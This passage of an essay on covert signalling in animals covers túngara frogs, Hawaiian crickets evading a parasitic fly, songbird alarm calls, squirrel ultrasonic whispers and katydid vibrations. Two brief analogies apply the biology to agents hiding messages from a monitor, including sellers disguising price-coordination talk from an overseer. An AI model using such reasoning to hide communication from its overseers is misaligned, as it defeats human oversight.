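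To test how this affected the two males' chances of mating, the researchers gave 24 females a choice between the slower calls of a swatting male and the faster, more complex calls of a rival that had felt his ripples. Females had an estimated 83% chance of choosing the rival over the swatting male, but a 46% chance of choosing him over an ordinary male that was not swatting. So the rival gained mainly because the swatting male had become less attractive. Five bats showed no clear preference for either male.

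The effect on the rival's calling is less certain outside the experiment, because a real male under attack alternates between calling and swatting. When the researchers alternated calls with strong swats, males added about as many chucks as they did for the calls alone, and they called more slowly. The swats therefore increased calling on their own but not when alternated with calls. The researchers do not know why, but they suggest that the mixture may overwhelm a male's senses or that he may take it as a sign that midges are nearby.

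In the later experiment, Leavell and colleagues found another drawback to swatting. When a male's swat rate rose by one standard deviation, a female's odds of choosing him fell to about 0.79 times their previous level, although the 95% interval (0.60 to 1.05) includes no effect. Frequent swatting also reduced the advantage of calling quickly. The swats had no effect on bats. A male who defends himself can therefore lose mates both because he calls less and because females dislike the swatting itself.

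One animal's signalling is therefore a poor guide to how an eavesdropper affects the whole group. Midges make the males they attack call less, but the mates those males lose may go to neighbours who are still calling openly. If the attacks are uneven, the males attacked least can keep using the conspicuous call and face less competition. However, the experiments covered pairs of callers, and nobody has yet measured the combined effect across a chorus in which several males are swatting midges and reacting to each other.

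### How dangerous are mating signals in general?

The túngara frog became a standard example because its eavesdroppers are so well known, so it may not be typical. *The exploitation of sexual signals by predators* (White, Latty and Umbers, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines 187 effects from 78 experiments on predators, parasites and parasitoids to estimate an average effect. Some experiments gave an enemy a choice between signals, while others placed signals or model animals in the wild and counted attacks.

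On average, enemies strongly preferred sexual signals when they had a choice, and signalling also led to many more attacks in the wild. In the University of Sydney's *Fatal attraction* (2022), White says that animals with sexual signals were roughly five times as likely to be attacked as those not signalling. The danger came from sounds and smells, while visual signals were on average no riskier than the controls. White suspects that predators avoid bright colours because the colours are unfamiliar, or because many poisonous animals use them as a warning.

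The results also varied widely between studies. *The exploitation of sexual signals by predators* concludes that signalling often adds no risk, or even reduces it. Bernal, Leavell and Page (2023) argue in *Assessing patterns of eavesdropper risk on sexual signals* that the way White, Latty and Umbers selected and combined the studies made the risk look smaller than it is.

Bernal and colleagues' first objection is that the meta-analysis left out studies in which the control received no attacks. By their count, this removed 101 of 216 records. In many of these, enemies attacked only the signalling animal, so excluding them probably lowered the estimated risk.

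White, Latty and Umbers defend the exclusion in *An Invited Reply* (2023). The results they left out had differences of about 8 to 35 standard deviations between signallers and controls, which they consider biologically impossible. They blame unsuitable controls, such as silent loudspeakers in open fields. A parasitoid fly has no reason to visit a silent loudspeaker but might still find a silent cricket, so there is good reason not to use such a study to measure how much signalling adds to an animal's risk. But the study still shows that the fly finds its host by sound, and dropping it removes a clear case of eavesdropping. The estimated average danger therefore depends partly on which studies are included, although both sides agree that signalling is dangerous on average.

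Bernal and colleagues also question the finding on visual signals. Of ten studies in which conspicuous colours seemed to reduce predation, nine used models. Many predators look for movement, so a motionless clay animal may be a poor test of how they treat a living one. In another study, blackbirds with an artificial red patch on their wings suffered less predation, but the patch was new to the local predators and may have made them cautious. White and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks eavesdropping always harms the signaller is disagreeing with the available experiments, but they do not defend the clay models individually. The apparent safety of visual signals is therefore in doubt, but this matters little for the frogs, since the evidence that enemies exploit sounds is much stronger.

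Another objection matters more for whether eavesdroppers select for covert signals. The meta-analysis did not include studies of how animals avoid eavesdroppers, and Bernal and colleagues argue that such defences are widespread because past predation was intense. An animal that now seems to signal safely may be using a signal that predators have already shaped. White and colleagues partly agree, describing their estimates as the baseline risk before any adaptations that make communication more private. Unlike a frog, a loudspeaker cannot stop calling as a bat approaches, so the fivefold increase is closer to the danger of signalling without any defence than to the danger that living animals face.

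Surviving signals are also a biased sample in the other direction. If eavesdropping eliminates some signals, nobody can run a field experiment on the animals that used to produce them, unless the loss is recent. So we cannot use the many animals that still signal openly to estimate how often open signaling survives the arrival of a new eavesdropper.

### Displays that become more conspicuous

The payoff model treats a signal's benefit as fixed while the danger rises, but for some animals the danger also changes how much the receiver values the signal. Male fiddler crabs of the species *Uca terpsichores* build arching sand mounds at their burrow entrances, which females approach when looking for mates. In *A Preference for a Sexual Signal Keeps Females Safe*, Kim, Christy and Choe (2007) made females perceive a greater risk from crab-eating birds. As the perceived risk increased, males with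 mounds became more attractive. The researchers argue that females benefit from signals that help them avoid birds while crossing open sand. An enemy that endangers the receiver can therefore increase the benefit of an open signal, which makes a covert one less useful. Bats that hunt calling males do not have this effect unless the call also makes females safer.

An Australian lizard, *Amphibolurus muricatus*, may show something similar, though the reason is less clear. It signals with movements, beginning its display by flicking its tail. In *Elaboration of a Movement‐Based Signal in the Presence of a Predator*, Khanna and Peters introduced an intruder to resident lizards with a simulated predator close by. The lizards spent more time flicking their tails when the predator was there, although Khanna and Peters had expected them to make their displays less noticeable.

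Khanna and Peters suggest that an intruder may pay less attention to the display when there is also a predator to watch, so the signaller has to do more to be noticed. In the payoff model, a fainter signal would then lose more of its benefit just when the danger increases. They also suggest that the movements let the signaller keep watching for a sudden attack and react quickly. But the lizards also licked the ground more often near the predator, so they may have been more active in general rather than adjusting the display for the intruder. Because the predator was simulated, the experiment could not show whether the extra tail flicking would have made a real one more likely to attack.

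## What happened to cricket song in Hawaii once a parasitic fly was listening?

Biologists were already studying the song of Hawaii's Pacific field cricket before it changed, whereas nobody saw how the túngara frog's call changed when bats first began to hunt it. A parasitic fly that finds its hosts by sound had reached the islands by 1989. By 2003 most male crickets on Kauai could no longer sing, and in the past decade males with new, much quieter songs have spread. The fly's hearing seems to have changed too.

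### From song to silence

*Decoupling of sexual signals and their underlying morphology facilitates rapid phenotypic diversification* explains that a male cricket sings by dragging a scraper on one wing across a row of small teeth on the other, which makes parts of the wings resonate. His calling song attracts females from a distance, and his courtship song encourages a nearby female to mount him.

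The fly, *Ormia ochracea*, comes from North America, and *Molecular biogeography and host relations of a parasitoid fly* reports that it had reached Hawaii by 1989. A female fly follows a male cricket's song and leaves larvae around him. The larvae burrow into his body and kill him in about a week. *When Does Sexual Signal Exploitation Lead to Signal Loss?* (Heinen-Kay and Zuk, 2019) reports that about 25% of the calling males caught on Kauai carried larvae. A male's lifetime risk was presumably higher, because that figure counts only males that were carrying larvae when caught.

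The crickets kept singing for years, but populations that lived with the fly had somewhat different songs and sang at different times of night. One early study found that males sang less during the hours when flies were most active. According to *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution*, flies and crickets lived together on Kauai for more than a decade before a mutation called flatwing appeared there between 2001 and 2003. Flatwing males develop wings like a female's, without the structures that make sound.

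By 2003, about 90% of the males on Kauai were flatwings. The mutation had spread in fewer than 20 generations, according to *Field cricket genome reveals the footprint of recent, abrupt adaptation*. Researchers dissected 121 flatwing males and found larvae in only one. Although a quarter of the callers carried larvae, open signalling persisted until a mutation offered an alternative. The long wait and sudden spread fit the replicator equation, in which selection cannot spread a variant until it exists.

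Silent males turned up on Oahu two years later and on the Big Island three years after that, but according to *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets*, nobody has found them outside Hawaii. The Kauai and Oahu forms come from separate mutations. Luck is a poor explanation for the spread of two mutations with the same effect, both in places where the fly lives, though it might explain the spread of one.

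Flatwing males still rub their wings together about as often as other males do, but they produce no song. Their silence therefore saves them little effort, so it is not an example of Krebs and Dawkins's conspiratorial whispers.

### Why mainland crickets still sing

The same fly attacks several species of field cricket in North America, but as far as Heinen-Kay and Zuk know, none of these species has evolved a flatwing form. They compared Hawaii with North America to work out when eavesdropping eliminates a signal instead of modifying it.

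Heinen-Kay and Zuk think the most important condition is danger that is both severe and constant. Hawaiian crickets breed all year and the fly is always present. On the mainland, flies are scarce in spring and peak in autumn, so a male who sings early in the season runs little risk. Some mainland populations with flies have evolved riskier songs than populations without them, perhaps because males gain by mating as much as possible before the flies become common. Mainland flies also have several host species, while Heinen-Kay and Zuk believed the Pacific field cricket was the only host in Hawaii.

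Silence also spreads more easily if receivers don't insist on the signal. Hawaiian females, especially those on Kauai, have fairly weak preferences about calling song. This may go back to the colonisation of the islands, when a female who waited for an excellent singer might never have met one. Females that grow up without hearing song also become less choosy, so as silent males spread and more females grew up in silence, silent males had an easier time mating.

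Silent males also need a way to find mates, and crickets already had one that didn't require singing. In satellite behaviour, a male sits quietly near a singer and intercepts the females that approach. Flatwing males do this, and males that grow up without hearing song are more strongly drawn to singers and walk around more. But satellite behaviour depends on other males singing, so once nearly every male is silent, they must rely on meeting females by chance.

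The genetics were also simple, since flatwing behaves as a change at a single place on the X chromosome. Male crickets have only one X, so one copy of the mutation is enough to silence a male, and selection can act on it immediately. A trait that needed many genes to change together would have spread more slowly. Heinen-Kay and Zuk are less sure that small populations matter, because a new mutation can spread quickly in a small population, but there is also less variation to begin with.

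A computer model by Weigel and colleagues, which Heinen-Kay and Zuk discuss, casts some doubt on the role of weak preferences. In populations of digital organisms, the signal disappeared completely only when females had no preference for it. When females had a preference, its strength made no difference to how common signal loss became. Yet in one Kauai population every male became a flatwing, although Hawaiian females still prefer the original song to any other. The fly may have been more dangerous than anything in the model, or being able to mate without song may have mattered more than the strength of the preference.

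### Where silence pays

Silence has disadvantages for crickets, and *Genomic signatures of adaptation across a landscape of crickets* (Rayner, Yusuf and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to weigh them against the danger from the fly. The team set traps at 11 sites on three islands, and half of the traps played cricket song. Over 489 ten-minute trials, the song traps caught 415 flies and the silent traps caught one.

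The researchers used the catch at each site to estimate how long a singing male could expect to go on reproducing. They assumed that he would otherwise live 29 days, that he sings for 7.6 minutes in the two hours after sunset, and that 61% of fly visits are fatal. The estimate averaged 16.5 days. If flies were the only factor, silent males would have about 2.08 times the fitness of singers. An earlier study had estimated silent males' mating success at 0.609 times that of singers. Multiplying the two gives a relative fitness of 1.27, so silence has a modest advantage on average.

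Sites varied widely around this average. On these assumptions, singing and silent males do equally well when flies arrive at about one in eight ten-minute playbacks. At one Kauai site with many singing males, the traps caught a single fly in 36 trials, and silent males had an estimated net fitness of only 0.61, compared with 2.26 at another Kauai site. Silence was clearly better at three of the 11 sites, and at most of the others the better option changed from night to night. These estimates are rough because the lifespan and infection figures come from related species and the mating penalty may differ between sites. Still, they suggest that the danger is less constant than Heinen-Kay and Zuk describe.

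This variation allowed Rayner and colleagues to test whether males are quieter where eavesdropping is stronger. They sequenced the genomes of 300 males and looked for gene variants that were more or less common where flies were abundant. Of the 40 variants they identified, 33 lay close to the region that controls curly-wing, another recent mutation that almost silences males. The flatwing region did not stand out, perhaps because several mutations produce flatwings, or because every male in some places already has flatwings. Of the cricket findings, the curly-wing result is the closest to a comparison of strong and weak monitoring pressure, although nobody assigned the flies to sites at random.

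At three sites where no males had been able to sing for several years, the traps still caught flies. The flies may be flying in from elsewhere, or they may be living on other crickets, since later work has shown that they are drawn to the songs of at least two other species in Hawaii. Either way, a cricket that regained its full song could still attract a fly, whereas in the robot experiment by Mitri and colleagues the danger faded along with the signal.

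Silence that benefits a male may also harm the population. Genetic diversity indicates that the number of breeding crickets fell sharply around the time the fly arrived and kept falling as silence spread. Crickets of both sexes invest less in reproduction when they grow up without song, so the researchers think the loss of singers could have made the decline worse.

### Purring and rattling

Researchers first noticed purring males at Kalaupapa on Molokai. Their wings have a different structure, and their song is quieter and higher than the original and covers a much wider range of frequencies. Before 2017, no sampled Hawaiian population had appreciable numbers of them, but surveys over the next few years found them in five populations on three islands. Some of these populations had previously contained only silent males. Rattling males appeared around the same time, with a song louder than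 a purr but still much quieter than the original.

In field tests published in 2021, researchers examined whether purring could attract females without attracting flies. They placed wild females one at a time in a long box with a loudspeaker and recorded whether they walked towards it. Females approached the original song, which biologists call typical song, in 78.3% of trials, purring in 19.1% and white noise in 9.2%. To test the flies, the researchers set three traps ten metres apart, each playing one of the sounds. Over 80 repeats, the trap playing typical song caught 47 flies, the one playing purring caught one and the one playing white noise caught none.

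The payoff model's ratio test is whether purring keeps a larger share of the typical song's benefit than of its risk. Some females walked towards white noise, so we first have to subtract the response to noise from the response to each song.

| Measure | Typical song | Purring | Purring as a share of typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Females approaching, minus the response to noise | 69.1% | 9.9% | 14% |
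| Flies per trap, songs played side by side | 0.59 | 0.012 | 2% |
| Flies per trap, purring played alone | – | 0.038 | 6.5% |

Purring keeps 14% of the benefit of typical song and 2% of the risk, so it passes. In the first comparison, a much louder song nearby may have drawn flies away from the purr. When the researchers played purring without any typical song nearby, they caught three flies at 78 traps. Dividing that rate by the 0.59 flies per trap for typical song puts the risk at 6.5%, which is still below 14%, so purring passes again. If purring takes no extra effort, it is the best choice when the expected loss from singing openly is between 0.9 and 6.7 times the benefit by the first estimate, or between 0.9 and 2.2 times by the second. Above that range, silence is better.

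However, the result would have reversed if those 78 traps had caught seven flies instead of three. The test also compared responses at different distances. The females started less than two metres from the loudspeaker, while the flies had to find the traps across open fields. A purr that attracts females at two metres might fail to at twenty, in which case the test would overstate its benefit.

### A fly with better hearing

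The fly has changed too. Wikle, Broder and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and behavioral evolution in an eavesdropper with a rapidly evolving host*, compared flies from Hawaii with flies from Florida. They raised both under the same laboratory conditions, so any differences had to be genetic rather than learned.

First they played pure tones to 48 flies and recorded activity in the nerves that run from the ears to the brain. The threshold is the quietest tone that produces a response, so a lower threshold means better hearing. Hawaiian flies had thresholds almost 7 decibels lower than Floridian flies both at 5 kHz, close to the pitch of the typical song (29.8 against 36.6 decibels), and at 10.1 kHz, the tone closest to an average purr (36.8 against 43.6). The Floridian flies heard better only at very high frequencies, perhaps because Florida has bats that hunt with ultrasound in that range.

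Next the researchers tethered flies on a ball that turned as they walked, and measured how loud a sound had to be before a fly walked towards it. Hawaiian flies responded to quieter pure tones than Floridian flies did at frequencies from 2 to 6.4 kHz. The gap was much larger for recorded songs, with the Hawaiian flies' threshold lower by 18.6 decibels for purring, 30.2 for rattling and 48.5 for the typical song. When the songs played at natural volumes, far more Hawaiian than Floridian flies responded to the new songs, purring and rattling.

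Wikle and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that an eavesdropper's hearing has evolved rapidly. It is less certain how much of the change is a response to the new songs. The biggest gain was for the typical song, so much of it may reflect the fly's move to a new host species, which began well before purring crickets appeared. The flies that founded the Hawaiian population might also have differed from Floridian flies by chance, although the researchers doubt that chance alone would improve hearing at the two frequencies that matter most. The comparison with Florida may also exaggerate the difference, because flies there attack almost exclusively one species of cricket, while flies in Arizona regularly use several and could already respond to a wider range of songs. Wikle and colleagues suggest testing other mainland populations.

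Even with better hearing, wild flies rarely find the new songs. In a field test on Oahu, the researchers caught 30 flies with one recording of the typical song, five with five rattling recordings and two with five purring ones. Loudness explains most of this. At the volumes in the laboratory tests, rattling is 20 decibels quieter than the typical song and purring is 40 decibels quieter. Because sound pressure falls in proportion to distance, their ranges should be about a tenth and a hundredth of the typical song's. A more detailed model, which also included pitch and the air's absorption of sound, predicts that Hawaiian flies can hear the typical song from over 100 metres away, rattling from about 11 metres and purring from about 1 metre.

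A 7-decibel gain in hearing at best slightly more than doubles the distance at which a fly can detect a song, which cannot make up for purring's hundredfold loss of range. In the model, better hearing lets Hawaiian flies detect the typical song from about 40 metres farther away, rattling from 3 metres farther and purring from 25 centimetres farther. Purring carries roughly 1% as far as the typical song for both kinds of fly. Hawaiian flies hear both open and covert signals better, but the ratio test depends only on how the two compare.

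Likewise, a monitor that becomes more sensitive to every kind of message may leave agents with as much reason as before to prefer the covert form. To change that, it has to get better at detecting the covert form in particular. The fly is under some pressure to improve in this way. *Behavioral responses of a parasitoid fly to rapidly evolving host signals* argues that an eavesdropper with no other way to find hosts is under strong selection to follow a changing signal. That pressure is weaker if Hawaiian flies can live on other crickets.

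Purrs vary widely between males, and in the laboratory flies responded most readily to those that were lower in pitch and covered a narrower range of frequencies. If wild flies do the same, selection should favour higher purrs that cover a wider range, as long as females can still hear them.

### Females that were already permissive

The first male to sing a new song gains nothing unless a female responds to it. Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals*, tested whether Hawaiian crickets avoided this problem because the females were not very selective to begin with. They played the songs to wild females from Hawaii and to females from Australia and French Polynesia, where the fly does not live and no males purr or rattle.

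In Hawaii, 46.6% of females walked towards rattling, compared with 5.4% in Australia, so a male who started to rattle in Australia would have attracted few females. The researchers then raised crickets from all three regions in the laboratory without letting the females hear any song, and the regional differences disappeared. Australian and Polynesian females became much more willing to approach rattling, although they had never heard it before, while Hawaiian females were as willing as before.

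Welsh and colleagues infer that the crickets' ancestors became less choosy when they heard little song, and that Hawaiian females later lost this flexibility and now respond readily whatever they have heard. Mated females may be choosier than virgins, which could account for part of the difference between wild and laboratory females. But the Australian females' response to an unfamiliar song suggests that some willingness to respond existed before the song did. Rattling males could therefore spread without females first evolving a new preference. Females also show no sign of having adapted to the song of their own area. Those from Hilo, where some males rattle and none purr, responded to the two songs in much the same way as Welsh and colleagues found at Wailua, where some purr and none rattle.

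Purring did much worse in these tests. In every region, females approached it no more often than they approached a silent loudspeaker. The researchers also modelled how far away females can hear each song, and estimated 24.4 metres for the typical song, 54 centimetres for rattling and less than 10 centimetres for purring. Purring would keep less than 0.5% of the typical song's range for females and about 1% for flies, and rattling about 2% for females and 11% for flies. Judged by hearing distance, both songs fail the ratio test, which counts against the idea that they are private signals.

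But the model probably underestimates how far away Hawaiian females can hear the new songs. It uses old measurements of crickets from Australia and French Polynesia, and treats each song as a single pitch, although the new songs spread over many pitches. In the experiment, nearly half of the Hawaiian females started a metre away and approached a loudspeaker playing a rattling song, almost twice the model's maximum hearing distance for that song.

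Rattling looks like a better candidate for a covert signal than purring. Even if every Hawaiian female approached the typical song and a tenth approached silence, rattling would keep about 40% of the benefit. In the Oahu field test, a rattling recording caught, on average, one thirtieth as many flies as the typical song. Comparing short distances with long ones is still a problem, but the gap between the share of the benefit kept and the share of flies caught is far wider than for purring.

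### Other explanations for the new songs

In 2019 Heinen-Kay and Zuk left purring out of their discussion because nobody knew whether the fly lived on Molokai. Later fieldwork found it there, even though the population no longer had any males with the typical song. This removes one objection to the idea that the fly caused the change, but doesn't prove that it did.

Purring could be a side effect of silencing. A mutation that distorts a male's wings protects him by muffling his song, and the faint sound that remains may not benefit him. If so, purring would not be a signal, because the females' response would not be the reason it persists. The results of Welsh and colleagues fit this explanation, but the small response in the 2021 tests counts against it.

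Purring may instead help a male after a female has found him. In separate courtship experiments, Hawaiian females accepted 57% of purring males and 60% of rattling males, compared with 40–50% of silent ones. Differences this small between separate experiments are weak evidence. But at Wailua, where nearly all males were once silent, most now purr, as one would expect if a faint sound is better than none. Purring could spread there by giving males an advantage over silent ones, even if it worked less well than the typical song.

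Chance is another possibility, particularly in populations that have shrunk as much as these. It is a weak explanation for several kinds of quieter male spreading on different islands within 25 years, but it could account for purring in a particular place. The genetic link between fly numbers and quieter males concerns curly-wing, so it does not rule out chance for purring. A stronger test would compare the matings and survival of purring, silent and typical males in enclosures with and without flies. If purring males do better than silent ones even without flies, females are responding to the purr. If they also do better than typical males, but only where there are flies, then eavesdropping by the flies gives the quieter song its advantage over the typical one.

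## How private are quiet alarm calls and other private channels?

Both flies and female crickets have trouble hearing a purring cricket. A sender would do better with a private channel, which is a medium or frequency range that intended receivers sense better than eavesdroppers do. Biologists have proposed private channels in sound, vibration, ultraviolet light and electricity. Showing that a channel is private requires evidence of what both eavesdroppers and intended receivers can sense. Researchers have tested both for few signals, including songbird alarm calls.

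### Thin calls for distant hawks

Many small songbirds have one call for mobbing, when they gather around a predator and harass it, and another for a hawk in flight. In 1955 Peter Marler argued that the structure of each call suits its use. Blumstein writes in *The Evolution of Alarm Communication in Rodents* that Marler pointed out that mobbing calls cover a wide band of frequencies and repeat rapidly, which makes them easy to locate. The hawk call, often written "seet", is a thin, high whistle. It covers a narrow band and fades in and out, so it should be hard to locate.

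This reasoning depends on how animals locate sounds. *The Evolution of Mammalian Sound Localization* (Heffner, 2016) describes two cues that mammals get from having two ears. One is the difference in arrival time, which works for low-frequency sounds and for complex high-frequency ones such as clicks. The other is the difference in loudness, which occurs because the head blocks part of the sound, although low-frequency waves bend around it.

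If birds use similar cues, they would find it hard to compare when a seet reaches each ear, because it has no sharp beginning or end. At 8 kHz, successive waves are also only about 4 cm apart, so a bird with ears a few centimetres apart could match a wave at one ear with the wrong wave at the other. The loudness cue should still work to some extent, especially for a predator with a wide head. Marler's argument therefore implies that seets are harder to locate than mobbing calls, but not that they are impossible to locate.

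Seets may also be hard for some hawks to hear at all. In hearing tests published in 1986, researchers trained great tits and European sparrowhawks, their main predator, to respond to tones for a reward. Both species heard best at 2 kHz, where the hawk was 6.5 decibels more sensitive than the tit. At 8 kHz, about the pitch of a seet, the tit was about 30 decibels more sensitive. The tit's mobbing call and the call it gives when fleeing from a nearby hawk are in the range that both species hear best. Tits give the seet mainly when a sparrowhawk is flying some way off.

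*The adaptive utility of Richardson's ground squirrel short-range ultrasonic alarm signals* (Wilson and Hare, 2006) cites estimates that tits can hear a seet from 31 metres away and sparrowhawks from 7, a ratio of between four and five. If sound faded only by spreading out, a 30-decibel advantage would let tits hear the call from about 30 times as far away as hawks. Air and leaves also absorb high-pitched sound, which probably explains most of the difference. Even so, tits can hear the warning over an area about 20 times as large as hawks can.

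A tit can give a "seet" alarm call without being overheard when a hawk is 20 metres away, but it loses this advantage once the hawk is within 7 metres. Tits stop giving seets as a hawk approaches that range, as the payoff model predicts if the chance of detection depends on distance.

In an Australian experiment, falcons detected and located alarm calls about as well as songbirds did, so the same gap in hearing did not appear. Wood, Sanderson and Evans (2000), in *Perception of terrestrial and aerial alarm calls by honeyeaters and falcons*, played calls to brown falcons and to two songbirds the falcons might hunt, New Holland honeyeaters and noisy miners, all in large cages. The calls were 5 to 20 decibels louder than the background. All three species easily located the wide-band alarm and distress calls. They also detected most of the narrow-band aerial alarm calls, but had difficulty locating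 them.

Australian songbirds give thin aerial alarm calls even though at least one of their predators hears them well, so predators' poor hearing can't be the general reason the calls take this form. The falcons' difficulty in locating the calls supports Marler's explanation.

Barn owls gave the opposite result. Schleidt and Shalter (1977), in *The Ability of Barn Owls Tyto alba to Discriminate and Localize Avian Alarm Calls*, played recordings to ten owls in a sound-room and watched which way they turned their heads. Seets and one other warning call drew the fewest responses, but every owl that did respond turned the right way. Schleidt and Shalter concluded that the owls had failed to respond for some reason other than difficulty in locating the calls. A hawk might have done worse, because barn owls are unusually good at hunting by ear, but it is clearly possible to locate a seet.

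### Detecting, locating and interpreting

These experiments involve two kinds of concealment. A distant sparrowhawk fails to detect the call, which in the payoff model lowers the chance of detection. A falcon detects the call but can't find the caller, which lowers the average loss after detection. Pug-nosed tree frogs that call almost in unison have this second kind of protection.

Being hard to locate suits an alarm call particularly well. The honeyeaters and miners had as much trouble locating the aerial alarm calls as the falcons did, but a bird that needs to dive for cover doesn't have to know who called. A mating call that nobody could locate would be of little use, because the female has to find the male.

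An eavesdropper may also detect and locate a signal without being able to interpret it, but this may not protect the sender. Kangaroo rats drum on the ground with their feet, both to advertise a territory and to let a snake know they have seen it. According to Blumstein, Randall and Matocq found that snakes did not distinguish the two kinds of drumming, and that hungry snakes approached territorial drumming while recently fed snakes moved away. Either kind leads a hungry snake to a kangaroo rat, so the snake loses little by confusing them.

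The order of importance is different for the two online sellers. An overseer who logs every message already knows who sent it, so the sellers can't gain by being hard to locate. But the overseer still has to work out what the message means, because it fines only price coordination, not harmless talk. Messages that are hard to interpret would therefore protect the sellers much better than they protect a kangaroo rat, unless the overseer fined everything it couldn't understand.

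### Ground squirrels that whisper

Richardson's ground squirrels warn each other of predators with a call at about 8 kHz, which people can hear. Researchers who showed a model predator to 181 squirrels noticed that ten made the movements of calling but produced only a faint sound of rushing air. They used ultrasonic equipment and found that these "whisper" calls were at about 48 kHz, far above the limit of human hearing, and lasted about a quarter of a second.

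To find out whether other squirrels respond to whisper calls, the researchers played four sounds to 19 squirrels at a site 60 kilometres away: whisper calls, audible calls, background noise and a pure tone at the whisper's main frequency. The squirrels spent more time on the lookout after whispers than after background noise, and more still after audible calls. Their responses to the pure tone and the whispers did not differ significantly, so the pitch seems to matter. But this result doesn't show whether they recognised an alarm call or reacted to any sudden sound at that pitch.

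A second playback experiment dealt with part of this problem by comparing the whispers with bursts of noise that had the same frequency limits and duration. Wilson and Hare played both sounds from a loudspeaker 3 to 5 metres away to litters of young squirrels that had first left the burrow within the previous five days. In the 11 litters they could analyse, the share of time spent on the lookout rose by 18 percentage points during the whispers and by 7 during the noise. The difference was statistically significant during the playback but not in the following 30 seconds. Nearly all the squirrels looked up at both sounds, but they stayed alert for longer when they heard the whispers.

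Whispers don't carry far. They measure 58 to 84 decibels half a metre from the squirrel, whereas audible calls measure 84 to 91 decibels at a full metre, and air absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones. The few listeners within range may be the ones that matter most to the caller, because newly emerged young stay close to the burrow, are easy prey and benefit greatly from a warning.

Wilson and Hare expected squirrels to whisper more when a predator was far away, because it might hear an audible call but not a whisper. They tested this with recordings from trials in which Hare had thrown a hat towards 103 squirrels, landing it up to 14 metres away. Of the calls that followed, 87 were audible, ten were ultrasonic whispers and six were a mixture. The hat was an average of 2.9 metres from squirrels that gave audible calls and 4.0 metres from those that whispered. Each extra metre multiplied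 the odds of a whisper rather than an audible call by about 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 2.10.

Ten whispers is a small sample, and the interval barely excludes the possibility of no effect. The microphones recorded nothing above 20 kHz. Hare identified a whisper by seeing a squirrel open its mouth and expand its chest without making an audible call, so the trials didn't confirm that each whisper contained ultrasound.

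The squirrels might also whisper for reasons unrelated to eavesdropping. They may put less effort into warning about a distant hat because it is less urgent than a close one. Some may also call loudly at close range to show the predator that they have noticed it. Blumstein notes that yellow-bellied marmots, which are also ground-dwelling squirrels, call more often and faster as a person approaches. This would make sense if they were showing the person that they had noticed. To separate these explanations, researchers could present predators that can and can't hear ultrasound at the same distance. If squirrels whisper to avoid being overheard, they should whisper more when the predator can't hear ultrasound.

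This is a doubtful private channel because those predators differ in what they can hear. Hawks, falcons, eagles and owls are insensitive to sounds above 15 kHz, but coyotes, red foxes, dogs and cats can hear frequencies at least as high as 48 kHz. A whisper protects against these mammals only because it fades quickly.

They may also be the predators a caller most needs to avoid. Sherman found that Belding's ground squirrels that called at a predator on the ground were stalked and killed more often than those that stayed silent, whereas squirrels that called at a bird of prey were more likely to escape. If Richardson's ground squirrels face the same risks, ultrasound conceals them best from birds of prey, the predators that make calling least dangerous. However, Blumstein knew of no other study that had compared the fates of callers and silent animals in this family. In 18 years of fieldwork,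 Barash saw predators make 13 kills, and none of the victims was calling. Blumstein also knew of no experiments on how predators respond to these squirrels' alarm calls, so the evidence that whispers keep predators away is based only on what predators can hear.

### A katydid with two channels

Males of *Docidocercus gigliotosi*, a katydid from the rainforest of Panama, sing by rubbing their wings together to produce very short ultrasonic chirps. Both sexes also signal by shaking their bodies up and down, which sends slow vibrations through the plant they stand on. Bats hunt the singers by ear but can't sense the vibrations.

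The bats are a serious threat. *The Signaller's Dilemma* reports that 202 of the 924 katydid wings (22%) collected from the roost of three bats came from this species. It also measures what a male gains and loses by using each channel.

| Measure | Song | Shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Average range | 27 m | About 4 m |
| Carbon dioxide produced per signal | 0.7 µl | 4.9 µl |
| Signals detected by the receiver's nerves | 84–89% | 95% |
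| False alarms per minute | 15–16.5 | 1.1 |

The researchers measured the song's range by carrying a living katydid away from a loudspeaker until a sound-sensitive nerve cell they were recording from stopped responding. To test vibrations, they shook the katydids' favourite roosting plant, whose leaves can be 3 metres long, and recorded the movement at different points. When they played these recordings back to katydids' legs, the nerves responded to the vibrations from every point. A shaking male can therefore signal to a female anywhere on his plant, but not to one on a separate plant nearby.

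If females were spread evenly over the forest floor, a signal with a range of 4 metres would reach only about 2% as many of them as one with a range of 27 metres. The real share is probably higher, because both sexes roost on these plants. Shaking also takes almost seven times as much energy per signal, judging by carbon dioxide output, although the researchers think both signals use little energy compared with walking or flying.

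Within its range, though, the private signal seems to be more reliable. The forest at night is full of insect sounds, and the nerves that respond to sound falsely signaled a song about once every four seconds. The nerves that respond to vibration gave a false signal about once a minute. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers counted a burst of nerve activity as a song if it lasted 20 milliseconds but as a vibration only if it lasted 200, which random activity is less likely to do. The longer limit was reasonable because each bout of shaking lasts about a second. The experiment measured only nerve activity, so it doesn't show whether females made fewer mistakes.

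So a private signal can lose most of its audience through short range and still be clearer to the few who receive it, although the simple payoff model may suggest that it has to be harder to pick out. Males can also use both signals. More than half of those recorded alternated between singing and shaking at times, sometimes with only a fifth of a second between the two. A song might bring a female to the plant, and the vibrations could then help her find the male.

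Over a month, males change how they use the two channels in a way that looks at first like a response to eavesdroppers. Around the new moon, they sang almost 600 times a night and shook fewer than 100 times. Around the full moon, they sang about as much but shook more than 700 times, so they added private signals to their open ones. The energy they used for signalling roughly tripled.

But the researchers stress that bats can't explain this change. These bats hunt less around the full moon, and the forest is about 13 decibels quieter then, so a male's song would be safer and easier for females to hear. If males were shaking to avoid bats, they should do it most around the new moon.

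The researchers suggest that the reason is the danger to females. Moonlight helps predators that hunt by sight, and a female crossing the forest to reach a singer is easy to notice. If females stay on their plants on bright nights, males have more to gain from a signal that works over a few metres. Nobody had tested this explanation, but it shows how a change in the receiver's behaviour can make a private signal more useful even as the eavesdropper becomes less dangerous. Bats may still have shaped the song, which is so brief that males spend less than 0.1% of the night singing.

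### Ultraviolet marks and electric pulses

Male swordtails of the species *Xiphophorus nigrensis*, a small freshwater fish, have stripes that reflect ultraviolet light. Their main predator, the Mexican tetra, eavesdrops on their visible ornaments. Earlier experiments found that tetras share some of female swordtails' preferences for male size, and that some tetras prefer males with the long "sword" on the tail.

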